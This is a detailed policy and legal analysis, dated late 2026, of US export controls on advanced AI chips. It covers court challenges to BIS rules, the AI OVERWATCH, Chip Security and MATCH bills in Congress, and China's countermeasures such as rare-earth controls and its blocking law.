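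The six Justices in the majority disagreed about whether they also needed the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress. Roberts relied on it in part, joined only by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result without it, as Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Learning Resources v. Trump* explains. Kavanaugh dissented with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito.

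The decision does not weaken the power to restrict exports. IEEPA lets the President prohibit imports or exports, and the Court ruled out only taxes. The statute's treatment of exports also supports the majority's reading. The word "regulate" applies to both imports and exports, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so reading "regulate" to include taxes would make the statute partly unconstitutional.

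The government's claims to power in foreign affairs did little to help it in *Learning Resources*. It conceded that the President has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, emphasizes that every Justice treated the case as a question of what Congress had authorized. The same approach would suit export controls, since the Constitution also gives Congress power over foreign commerce. Under that approach, BIS could not fill a gap in ECRA simply by pointing out that chips matter to national security.

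The Supreme Court has not settled whether the major questions doctrine applies to foreign affairs. Kavanaugh argued in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) that it does not, because Congress usually intends to give Presidents broad discretion in that area. In February 2026, three Justices applied it to a program that Trump had used to pressure other governments. Kagan's group did not rely on the doctrine, so neither view has a majority.

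The tariffs and the chip controls differ mainly in their statutes. Trump's lawyers had to infer the power to impose tariffs from a word that does not mention them. ECRA tells the President to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers and tells the Secretary of Commerce to require licenses, so requiring a license for a chip shipment uses the power Congress named. The tariff case helps opponents of the controls more where BIS goes beyond those words, as it arguably does with rentals.

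The importers also had a procedural advantage, because Congress has given the Court of International Trade jurisdiction over tariff disputes. The Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in the case that came through that court. The toy company Learning Resources had sued in an ordinary district court instead, and the Supreme Court ordered that court to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Vacates IEEPA Tariffs*. Export control cases belong in the ordinary district courts, where the ultra vires test applies.

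### A license requirement for every country

No one can usefully challenge a worldwide license requirement now, because BIS rescinded the only one it published. If BIS issued another, exporters would cite the "only to the extent necessary" clause in ECRA's policy statement.

No provision forbids BIS from requiring licenses for allies, though this limit comes closest of those in ECRA. Whether a license requirement for Denmark is necessary depends on facts about smuggling and a judgment about risk, and the D.C. Circuit will not review either under this test.

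The major questions doctrine would be the exporters' best argument, since a requirement covering all sales of AI chips would affect a huge industry. To accept it, even the three Justices who applied the doctrine to tariffs would have to find that a statute that expressly covers exports, and lists no countries, is not clear enough. Exporters would have a stronger claim if BIS used the requirement to collect money, because ECRA bans fees for license applications and ultra vires review enforces specific prohibitions of that kind. Such review would also enforce the clause that keeps BIS from regulating the informational materials that IEEPA protects.

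### Rented computing power

The Oslo company has a better legal argument but faces much the same obstacle. ECRA covers commodities, software and technology, and renting out a chip does not supply any of these. WilmerHale says it is unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule. In ordinary review, the company could compare its case with the tariffs. A power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them, and a power to control transfers of goods likewise need not include a power over services.

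It could also make a stronger major questions argument than an opponent of worldwide licensing could. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court was suspicious of an agency that found a major new power in an old statute after Congress had repeatedly declined to grant that power. BIS told companies for years that it did not regulate this service, and the Senate has not passed the bill that would let BIS do so.

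The doctrine does not fit an ultra vires case, however, because it requires a court to deny an agency power that Congress has not clearly granted. In an ultra vires case, a court can intervene only if Congress has clearly prohibited what the agency did, and ECRA's silence about services is not a prohibition. The government would also cite the catch-all power that led the court to rule against the textile mill.

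The company could try to distinguish that case. There, Commerce used an ordinary export restriction against the mill, and the parties disputed only its reason for doing so. With existing rentals, nothing is exported, so the question is whether BIS is using an export power at all.

A related argument would avoid the ultra vires test. Section 4821 exempts only functions exercised under ECRA from the APA, so if ECRA does not cover rentals, the APA applies to a rule about them. FedEx made a similar argument in one sentence of a footnote. The D.C. Circuit said that it repackaged the ultra vires claim, and that FedEx had forfeited it anyway by not developing it. A company that made the argument central to its case, and based it on the word "functions", might get a fuller answer, perhaps from another circuit.

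Even so, BIS would probably win on new shipments under either kind of review, because selling chips to a data center is an export or a transfer under any reading. Its case is weaker for existing rentals, but an operator that missed the deadline might never face a penalty case in which it could contest the rule. BIS could instead refuse the operator's next license, and section 4821 largely keeps that decision out of court.

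### Penalties for past conduct

The strongest likely claim would come from an American server maker that shipped to a data center in Johor in 2024, knowing that one Chinese company would use most of the site. BIS now says that such a sale needed a license under its 2023 rule. If BIS sought a penalty, the server maker could argue that the government never gave it the fair notice that due process requires under the Fifth Amendment.

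Because this is a constitutional claim, section 4821 does not block it, and the company does not have to prove a flagrant violation of ECRA. The company could raise the claim as a defense at the hearing and again in court.

The precedents are fairly good for the server maker. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against two broadcasters because the FCC had changed its policy on brief indecency after the programs aired. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit threw out a fine because the company could not have worked out the agency's interpretation from the regulations and other public statements. The server maker could argue that the 2023 rule used the word "for" without mentioning a 50 percent test, and that guidance pointed the other way.

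The company also has a statutory argument. Section 552 of the APA, which section 4821 leaves in force, requires agencies to publish their general interpretations. It protects people from being harmed by an interpretation that the agency should have published but did not, unless they actually knew of it. If BIS held the 50 percent view in 2023 but first published it in November 2026, BIS would have to explain why section 552 does not protect the company.

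FedEx also complained of poor notice, and lost. Millett wrote that a rule is unconstitutionally vague only if it sets no discernible standard, and that even trained lawyers may need to consult other sources to understand a law. But FedEx lost partly because BIS had applied its interpretation publicly for decades and FedEx had already settled two cases based on it, warnings the server maker did not have.

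BIS would answer that "for" has an ordinary meaning, that the company knew who would use the servers, and that it could have asked BIS for an advisory opinion, as the regulations allow. This argument is stronger if one Chinese customer leased the whole site than if it used 55 percent of it.

Even if the company won completely, it would escape only the penalty. BIS could still apply the 50 percent test to every sale after November 2026, because everyone had notice of the test by then.

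### Plaintiffs, timing and what they could win

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the government caused and a court can remedy. The Oslo company has standing because the rule threatens its existing contract and applies to anyone who holds the chips. Its foreign status does not matter for an ultra vires claim, as the Xinjiang mill's case shows. Its Shanghai customer could also claim an injury, though courts would probably be unsympathetic. American chip makers and cloud companies have standing if they lose identifiable sales.

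Fewer companies are willing to sue than have standing to, because companies that sell or use advanced chips constantly need BIS's cooperation, and most prefer to negotiate. Morrison Foerster advised clients to consider raising their concerns with the agency or in public comments, either directly or through trade associations. A trade association is also well placed to sue, because it can do so if one of its members would have standing, and it has no license applications of its own for BIS to refuse. An operator whose business depends on Chinese customers has the least to lose by suing, since the rule may put it out of business anyway.

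Such an operator would probably ask for a preliminary injunction before the February deadline to suspend the rule during the case. It would have to show that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money could not later repair, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor an injunction. The mill failed to show that it was likely to win. The D.C. Circuit has left open whether severe harm can make up for a weaker legal case, but the company would still have to raise a serious legal question. The rental claim might meet that lower standard, though judges seldom find that the public interest favors suspending a national security rule.

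A final victory might help only the company that won it. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to block a government policy for everyone, and that they should give relief only to the plaintiffs. The Court left open whether a judge can still strike down a whole rule under the APA, but an ultra vires case does not offer that possibility. If the Oslo company won such a case, BIS could go on enforcing the rule against a competitor in Stockholm until the competitor sued too, although any appeals court ruling would bind the lower courts in its circuit.

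## What Congress can add or take away

Courts rarely question BIS's export decisions, so Congress, which gave the agency its power, is the strongest legal check on it. The President can't license a sale that a valid statute forbids. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson explained in a much-cited opinion that a President's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

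Congress can amend ECRA at any time, but it needs the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. That makes it hard to take discretion away from a President who wants to keep it. Lawmakers who want tighter controls on China have therefore tried to attach three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. When Trump vetoed the act in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, Congress overrode him within days.

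Congress has used the defense bill to control a technology directly before. In 1998 it moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's rules to the State Department's stricter rules for arms, after investigations into whether American companies had helped China improve its rockets. European manufacturers then advertised satellites without American parts, and Congress didn't let the President move satellites back until January 2013. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, cites the 1998 law to argue against the chip provisions. The comparison with chips is imperfect, since European companies could already build good satellites and few foreign companies can match Nvidia. But it shows how long Congress can take to correct a control it has written into law.

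### Why Congress can't veto a license by itself

Congress used to give itself the power to overrule officials without the President's approval. Under the 1979 Export Administration Act, for example, the two houses could end a ban on farm exports by passing a resolution that was not sent to the President.

The Supreme Court ended this practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. Immigration officials suspended his deportation, but the law let either house of Congress cancel the suspension, and the House did so in 1975. The Court held that the House's vote was a legislative act, because it changed the legal rights of someone outside Congress. The Constitution requires both houses to pass such an act and present it to the President.

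Congress therefore can't give a committee, or even both houses together, the power to block a chip license. It can require BIS to notify committees and wait before issuing one, because the wait only gives Congress time to pass a law. It can also set up a quick vote on a joint resolution, which becomes law the same way a bill does.

Arms sales have worked this way since 1986, when Congress replaced its legislative veto with a joint resolution of disapproval. The President must notify Congress of large sales, usually 30 days in advance. Congress has never blocked a sale by this method, although it has come close.

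| Year | Proposed sale | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Radar planes for Saudi Arabia | The House voted against the sale under the old veto, but the Senate let it go ahead, 52–48 |
| 1986 | Missiles for Saudi Arabia | Both houses voted against the sale, Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him |
| 2019 | Weapons for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Both houses passed three resolutions, Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override him |
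| 2020 | Fighter jets and drones for the United Arab Emirates | The Senate rejected the resolutions |

The process still has some effect on sales. Reagan dropped shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the 1986 package to win enough votes. By custom, the State Department also consults senior members of the relevant committees before it formally notifies Congress, and their objections can delay a sale for years. But the law doesn't require this consultation, and the 2019 sales went ahead because the administration declared an emergency, which let it skip the waiting period under the arms-export law.

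### Overturning a rule

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a faster way to cancel a regulation. Agencies must send new rules to both houses, which can then pass a joint resolution of disapproval. Senators can't filibuster the resolution, so it doesn't need the 60 votes normally needed to end debate on a bill. The President can still veto it. Nearly all the successful resolutions have come soon after a change of party in the White House, when the new President supported cancelling his predecessor's rules.

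ECRA doesn't exempt BIS's rules from the Congressional Review Act. If an agency issues a rule late in a session, the next session of Congress gets a fresh period to disapprove it, so the new Congress can vote on the Remote Access Rule in 2027. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales was issued too early to qualify.

If Congress disapproved the Remote Access Rule, the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement would arguably return to the printed regulations. BIS used the Remote Access Rule to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, and the law treats a disapproved rule as if it had never taken effect. BIS also couldn't issue another rule in "substantially the same form" without a new law, so it might permanently lose the data-center control.

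The act covers only general rules. Congress can't use it against BIS's approval of one sale to one company, however large.

### Money and information

Congress also decides how much BIS can spend and on what. For years it has used spending bills to stop agencies from requiring export licenses for low-value gun parts going to Canada. A similar clause could bar BIS from spending money on approving H200 sales to China, although Congress would have to renew it each year.

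A company needs a license whether or not BIS has staff to read its application, so if Congress cut off the money for licensing but left the license requirement in place, sales would stop. To help exporters, Congress would have to forbid spending on the requirement or on its enforcement, as it did for gun parts.

ECRA already requires the government to notify two committees at least 30 days before it licenses militarily useful goods for a country whose government supports terrorism, but it sets no similar requirement for China. BIS must also give license records to a committee with jurisdiction if the chair or the senior minority member asks. The records are confidential, but the full committee can release them if it finds that secrecy is against the national interest.

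Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made BIS's approvals of chips for Chinese buyers public by releasing licensing records on November 19, 2026. None of the chips had shipped as of May, the date of the records, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Committees can subpoena documents and witnesses if they don't get what they ask for. Subpoenas work better against companies such as Nvidia than against officials, because the Justice Department generally decides whether to prosecute someone who defies Congress, and it rarely prosecutes members of its own administration.

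### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, the month President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

The original text, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), banned no particular chip permanently. In June 2026 Mast offered a stricter version as an amendment to the House defense bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would apply to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, to other arms-embargoed countries that the Secretary of State designates, and to companies with headquarters or parents in any of them. The June version would work as follows:

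1. All existing licenses to supply these buyers with covered chips would end on the day the bill became law.
2. BIS would have to deny new applications within one business day, until two weeks after the Commerce Secretary gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy".
3. BIS could then approve some chips, but only after sending two committees the application, the proposed license and several certifications at least 30 days in advance.
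4. BIS would have to refuse every license for a "restricted" chip.

A chip is restricted if its TPP is 21,000 or more, which would bar Nvidia's B200 but not the H200 or AMD's MI325X. For chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, the limit is 4,800, or lower if the chip is dense enough. Nvidia therefore couldn't design a new chip for China with half the H200's computing power. It could sell only older models, which become less attractive each year.

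The temporary ban in step 2 has no fixed end because the bill sets no deadline for the strategy. A Commerce Secretary who wanted to allow H200 sales could submit the strategy within weeks, while one who opposed the sales could prolong the ban by not finishing it.

The certifications in step 3 could be the bigger obstacle to sales. BIS would have to certify that there are "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure that the buyer has never supported a restricted country's military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities and never will. It would also have to state that the US government has no information to the contrary. An official would struggle to sign that statement for Tencent while the Pentagon listed it as having ties to the Chinese military. The other certifications concern the supply of chips to American customers, the US lead in computing power, and national security generally.

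A court probably wouldn't review a doubtful certification, because the provisions would become part of ECRA and share its exemption from ordinary review. But a court could enforce the duty to refuse licenses for restricted chips, because "shall deny all licenses" is the kind of specific prohibition that courts enforce even under ultra vires review. It would be hard to find a plaintiff, though, since the chip maker and its customer would both want the license, and members of Congress generally can't sue over how officials carry out a law.

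### How much a 30-day review is worth

Supporters compare the process with the review of arms sales. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on China, says the bill would extend a review that Congress has used since 1976. The bill is stricter than the arms-sale law in one respect, because neither version of the bill has an emergency waiver.

The June version is weaker in another respect. The original bill used the Senate's fast procedure for arms sales, which limits debate and lets a simple majority pass a resolution, and it gave resolutions priority in the House. The June text dropped both, so a committee chair could let a resolution expire by doing nothing, and a minority of senators could filibuster it.

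The resolution would also have to become law within 30 days. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to consider a bill, so both houses would need to finish in about 18 days to leave him his full time. If he vetoed it, they would have to override the veto within the same 30 days. Under the June text, BIS must wait 60 days on applications submitted in midsummer, but Congress still has only 30 to block the license. Congress could pass a law against the sale later, but the chips might already be in China.

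The review would be useful mainly because lawmakers would learn the buyer, quantity and conditions before a sale instead of months afterward. They could then make the sale politically difficult to approve.

### How long the ban would last

Published accounts differ on how long the version in the final defense bill would ban stronger chips. Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote on December 4 that it would block sales of chips like the B200 "for at least 18 months". Lau and colleagues describe the updated ban as permanent.

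Both descriptions could fit a ban with no end date that BIS can relax after a fixed period, as in the June text. That text let BIS change the technical limits starting 24 months after the strategy reached Congress, if it consulted the committees 30 days beforehand and won a majority vote of the interagency committee that handles licensing disputes. The original bill had an 18-month period for changing its definitions. The final bill may therefore combine the June ban with the 18-month period, though only the published text can confirm that.

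Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who leads the effort in the Senate, says the bill turns Trump's own restrictions into law (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). That is mostly true of the B200, which the administration already refuses to let China have. But Trump could change that policy at any time, which the bill would prevent. It would also cancel the H200 licenses his administration granted.

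### An exemption for trusted American companies

The bill would limit BIS's power to refuse licenses in one significant way. "Trusted" American companies could place covered chips in most of the world without the licenses BIS now requires based on the destination country or the location of the buyer's headquarters, as long as they kept ownership and control of the chips. The exemption would not cover China or other arms-embargoed countries.

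To qualify, a company would have to meet security standards, screen its customers and undergo yearly audits or attestations. It would have to keep at least half its computing power in the United States, and owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10 percent of the company. A qualifying American cloud company that now needs a license to install H200s in Vietnam could install them without one. BIS would have to create the program within 90 days, but it would decide who qualified and could still exclude a company.

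The June text predates the Remote Access Rule and doesn't mention the section of the regulations that contains the new data-center control. A trusted company would therefore still need a license to rent more than the threshold amount of computing power to a firm in Shanghai. The exemption would protect American companies from a revived worldwide licensing requirement only if BIS put that requirement in one of the sections the bill names.

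Mast said in November that the White House had since added provisions on Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centers, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. If their wording expressly covers remote access, the provisions would give BIS much of the future authority it sought in the stalled Remote Access Security Act. They wouldn't settle whether rentals before 2026 were legal.

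### The Chip Security Act

BIS can refuse a sale to a suspicious buyer, but it often can't tell where chips go after a lawful sale. The Chip Security Act would address this gap. The Senate version, from Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton, would require location tracking on advanced chips. Exporters would have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place or showed signs of tampering, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42–0 in March. Eastland describes the final version as requiring either location tracking or some way to monitor inventory.

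One way to track a chip is to time its replies to a server in a known place. The server sends a coded message, and the chip answers using a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds must have come from less than 500 kilometers away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is weaker evidence, since a poor connection can also cause delay. The chip's location also doesn't show who is renting it.

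The requirement would cover more countries than the other two bills, because it would apply to chips sent abroad generally. For example, a hospital in Denmark that can buy an H100 server without a license would receive one whose location could be traced.

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group objected that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, wrote in a September 3 letter that even the impression of growing government control over American technology would be harmful because it would reinforce the view that foreigners can't trust American products.

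Nvidia has since weakened the feasibility objection. On November 30 it announced that specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits. The objection about trust is harder to dismiss, because a foreign government might accept that BIS should know where a chip is and still worry about what else Washington could make the chip do later. Supporters answer that smuggling also damages trust in American companies, and that better tracking could make it easier to approve sales to countries that BIS now considers risky.

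### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act concerns chipmaking machines rather than chips. As introduced in April 2026, it would ban the sale of deep ultraviolet lithography machines to all of China and name five Chinese semiconductor companies as restricted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

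The main foreign suppliers are the Dutch company ASML and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron. The bill would give their governments 150 days to match the American restrictions. If they didn't, BIS would have to extend US jurisdiction to foreign chipmaking tools built with American technology, according to FDD Action (2026). BIS already claims this power under the foreign direct product rule, but for some machines it has chosen not to use it if the exporting country has its own controls.

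It would also strengthen the legal basis for controlling foreign tools. One objection to the foreign direct product rule is that Congress never clearly told BIS to regulate goods that foreigners make abroad, and for these tools Congress would now have done so. But chip makers could argue that BIS lacks this authority over foreign-made AI chips, because Congress expressly ordered worldwide reach for tools and not for chips.

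Supporters say the bill would stop the United States and its partners from selling China machines it can't build (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*). Industry groups expect it to damage US diplomacy, and the Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* warns more generally that controls in a statute would be nearly impossible to change, while an administration can now revise them as it likes. Both sides describe a law under which allies couldn't hold out for a friendlier official in Washington and US officials couldn't offer to relax the controls in return for something else.

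ASML got one concession in the negotiations. The original bill would have stopped companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the final version would let them do so with US permission, according to Eastland. This returned some discretion to BIS, which would decide whether Chinese factories could keep those machines running.

### The GAIN AI Act and this year's defense bill

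In 2025, Banks also tried to pass the GAIN AI Act, which would have made companies offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its defense bill, but negotiators removed it from the final version after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that American companies should get the best chips first. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million opposing the bill and that he had called it "detrimental" to the United States. Huang answered that he didn't recall the remark or know the details of the bill. BIS had meanwhile adopted part of the idea as the supply condition on H200 sales to China. BIS can drop that condition when it chooses, but it couldn't drop a requirement set by statute.

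The three bills have got further than the GAIN AI Act did. The Senate's version of the defense bill contained all three, while the House passed its version without comparable chip provisions. The Senate put off a vote on the defense bill until after the November elections. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain, mainly because of disputes over total military spending and Iran.

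Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company, has been under investigation over chip smuggling.

Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reports that Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Banking Committee, was the last leader whose consent the negotiators needed, and that he agreed on December 3. As of December 4, Congress had not published the final text, and neither house had voted on it. The provisions could still change, as the GAIN AI Act's removal showed. Administration officials had helped with parts of the bills, but Trump had not endorsed them.

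The president could also use a "pocket veto" on the defense bill. If it reaches him after about December 22, the current Congress will probably end before his ten days to consider it are up, and the bill will die unless he signs it. Congress couldn't override this veto, and the next Congress would have to start again with a new bill.

### Which powers the bills would limit

Congress can limit BIS's discretion by forbidding it to approve exports or by forbidding it to refuse them. The bills mostly forbid approvals. The table is based on the June text of the AI OVERWATCH Act and published descriptions of the other bills.

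| Provision | Power to approve | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH: ban on restricted chips | Removed for countries of concern | Unchanged |
| AI OVERWATCH: end of existing licenses | Past approvals canceled | Unchanged |
| AI OVERWATCH: certifications and 30-day wait | Limited | Unchanged |
| AI OVERWATCH: trusted American companies | Unchanged | Limited for companies that BIS designates |
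| Chip Security: tracking and reporting | Sales must meet a new condition | Unchanged |
| MATCH: ban on selling certain tools to China | Removed | Unchanged |
| MATCH: duty to control allies' tools after 150 days | BIS can no longer leave them uncontrolled | Extended to more foreign sales |
| GAIN AI (dropped in 2025): American customers first | Would have been limited | Unchanged |

This pattern reflects the politics. Most lawmakers who are unhappy with BIS think it allows too many sales to China, and Senate Democrats accuse Trump of bargaining away the controls. The White House replies that its export controls are the most rigorous in modern history. Allied governments and foreign buyers, who have more reason to want limits on license refusals, have no votes in Congress.

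The bills don't narrow ECRA's general grant of power or define "only to the extent necessary", so a future administration could still require a license for every country. Congress could do either in one sentence of law, and it could also allow license requirements for close allies only when there is evidence that buyers there are diverting chips.

### After January 3, 2027

Democrats take control of both houses on January 3. They will have at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The new majorities can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and write spending bills without Republican votes in committee. Senate Democrats have promised to investigate Nvidia's leadership and Trump's part in Huang's return. House Democrats are also examining whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced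 his decisions. Megaspeed is another likely subject. The New York Times reported that Commerce agents had investigated the company for months before Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the Justice Department then took over the case. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on November 23.

New laws will still need Republican support. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans would have to support it. A much larger share of Republicans backed the chip bills in committee, but they weren't voting against a veto by their own party's President.

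## What other governments can do

Foreign governments can respond to a BIS rule by offering or withholding something the United States wants, forbidding companies on their territory to obey the rule, complaining to the World Trade Organization (WTO), or cooperating in the hope of better terms. China has tried all of these except cooperation. The countries that BIS added to its license list in November 2026 have mostly promised to cooperate.

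### Rare earths and the Affiliates Rule

China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets and many electronic parts, and dominates the supply of several minor metals used in chips. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a step widely seen as retaliation for new US limits on chip technology, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025, after President Trump announced worldwide tariffs, China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths.

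The biggest clash began with the Affiliates Rule, the BIS rule of September 2025 that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Exporters could previously check a customer's name against the list. Under the Affiliates Rule they would have to find out who owned the customer and add together the stakes of all listed owners. If one listed Chinese company owned 30 percent of a factory in Vietnam and another owned 20 percent, an exporter would need a license to sell the factory an American testing machine, even if the factory itself was not listed. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) points out that the test is ownership, not control. A listed company with 49 percent of the shares and the right to appoint the whole board would not bring the factory under the rule.

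China responded on October 9, 2025 with controls on rare earths, batteries and synthetic diamonds. For the first time, its Ministry of Commerce claimed authority over goods made abroad, in terms "highly similar" to BIS's foreign direct product and de minimis rules, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *China's Major Escalation Of Export Control Measures* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) puts the Chinese threshold at 0.1 percent of a product's value, while BIS normally uses 25 percent. A European company would have needed Beijing's permission to sell a $50 million chipmaking machine that contained $50,000 worth of Chinese rare earths.

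Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software. He and President Xi Jinping then met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October and agreed on a truce. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, which Bloomberg Law's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) called one of the administration's key concessions. China suspended its October controls for a year, along with the stricter rules on gallium and similar materials for American buyers, as Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) describes. China also promised general licenses for American users of rare earths and several other minerals.

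The concession barely affected AI chips. BIS already required a license to supply covered chips to any company with a Chinese ultimate parent, whether or not BIS had listed the company, and that requirement stayed in force. The Affiliates Rule would have mattered much more for weaker chips, factory tools and ordinary American goods. China got BIS to set aside a broad new restriction six weeks after the agency published it, but the presumption of denial for the strongest chips remained.

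The rule was due to return automatically on November 10, 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension. Trump and Xi agreed at a Washington summit in September 2026 to prolong their truce by two months, but BIS didn't publish a matching extension until November 9. It gave no substantive reason for the extension, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), and put off considering companies' comments on the rule. China also extended its suspension of the October controls on November 9.

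| Measure | Suspended until |
|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | January 10, 2027 |
| China's October 2025 controls on rare earths, batteries and synthetic diamonds | January 10, 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | January 27, 2027 |

Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) warns that the text of the Affiliates Rule hasn't changed, so exporters still have to prepare for it. If the two governments do nothing, the rule will return in January.

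American officials also complained repeatedly that magnets were arriving more slowly and in smaller quantities than they had expected under the deal. After the September summit, the White House still said it aimed to get shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China had suspended its newest controls, but it still required licenses under the older ones and could approve them slowly.

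### China's response to the Remote Access Rule

The United States refused to negotiate over its chip controls at the September summit, according to the Cyprus Mail commentary *Trump-Xi meeting just kicked can down the road* (2026). China seems to have believed it was at least protected from new controls. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a "tacit understanding" that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing. BIS announced the Remote Access Rule on November 16, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen to meet Xi again.

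Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* reports that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". The Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but on November 24 it extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban. Neither Trump's opening remarks to Xi nor China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting mentioned chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

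China may have held back because it saw the rule as the work of other officials and Trump as the person most likely to prevent more such rules. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, made this argument in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump*, calling Trump Xi's best option. Trump gave this view some support that week by telling Fox News that the United States might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, in two or three years. China's mineral controls also become somewhat less effective with use, because each interruption gives American companies another reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere.

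China has been more willing to use smaller measures. In August 2026 it responded to a series of US restrictions, some of them on AI and chips, by imposing strict reviews on drone-part exports and banning dealings with several American organizations. In October it proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including some related to large models and chip design, to its list of technologies whose export is banned or requires permission, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). BIS has not relaxed its chip rules in response to any of these measures.

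Beijing can also refuse chips that BIS allows, as it did with the H200. That refusal blocked sales that US officials had defended as good for American technology, but it did not loosen US controls on better chips.

### Laws that forbid compliance

A blocking law makes it illegal for companies to obey certain foreign rules. China has had one since 2021 and strengthened it on April 13, 2026 with State Council Decree 835, on "improper" extraterritorial jurisdiction. Under the decree, the Ministry of Justice decides whether a foreign measure is improper. It considers whether the measure violates international law, how closely the regulated conduct is connected with the foreign country, and how much the measure harms China.

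Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) goes through what can follow:

- Nobody may implement the measure or help to implement it, and the ministry can order a particular company not to.
- The government can put foreigners who promote or carry out the measure on a Malicious Entity List, then freeze their Chinese assets, fine them or ban them from trading with China.
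- Chinese companies that lose money because someone obeyed the measure can sue for compensation in a Chinese court.

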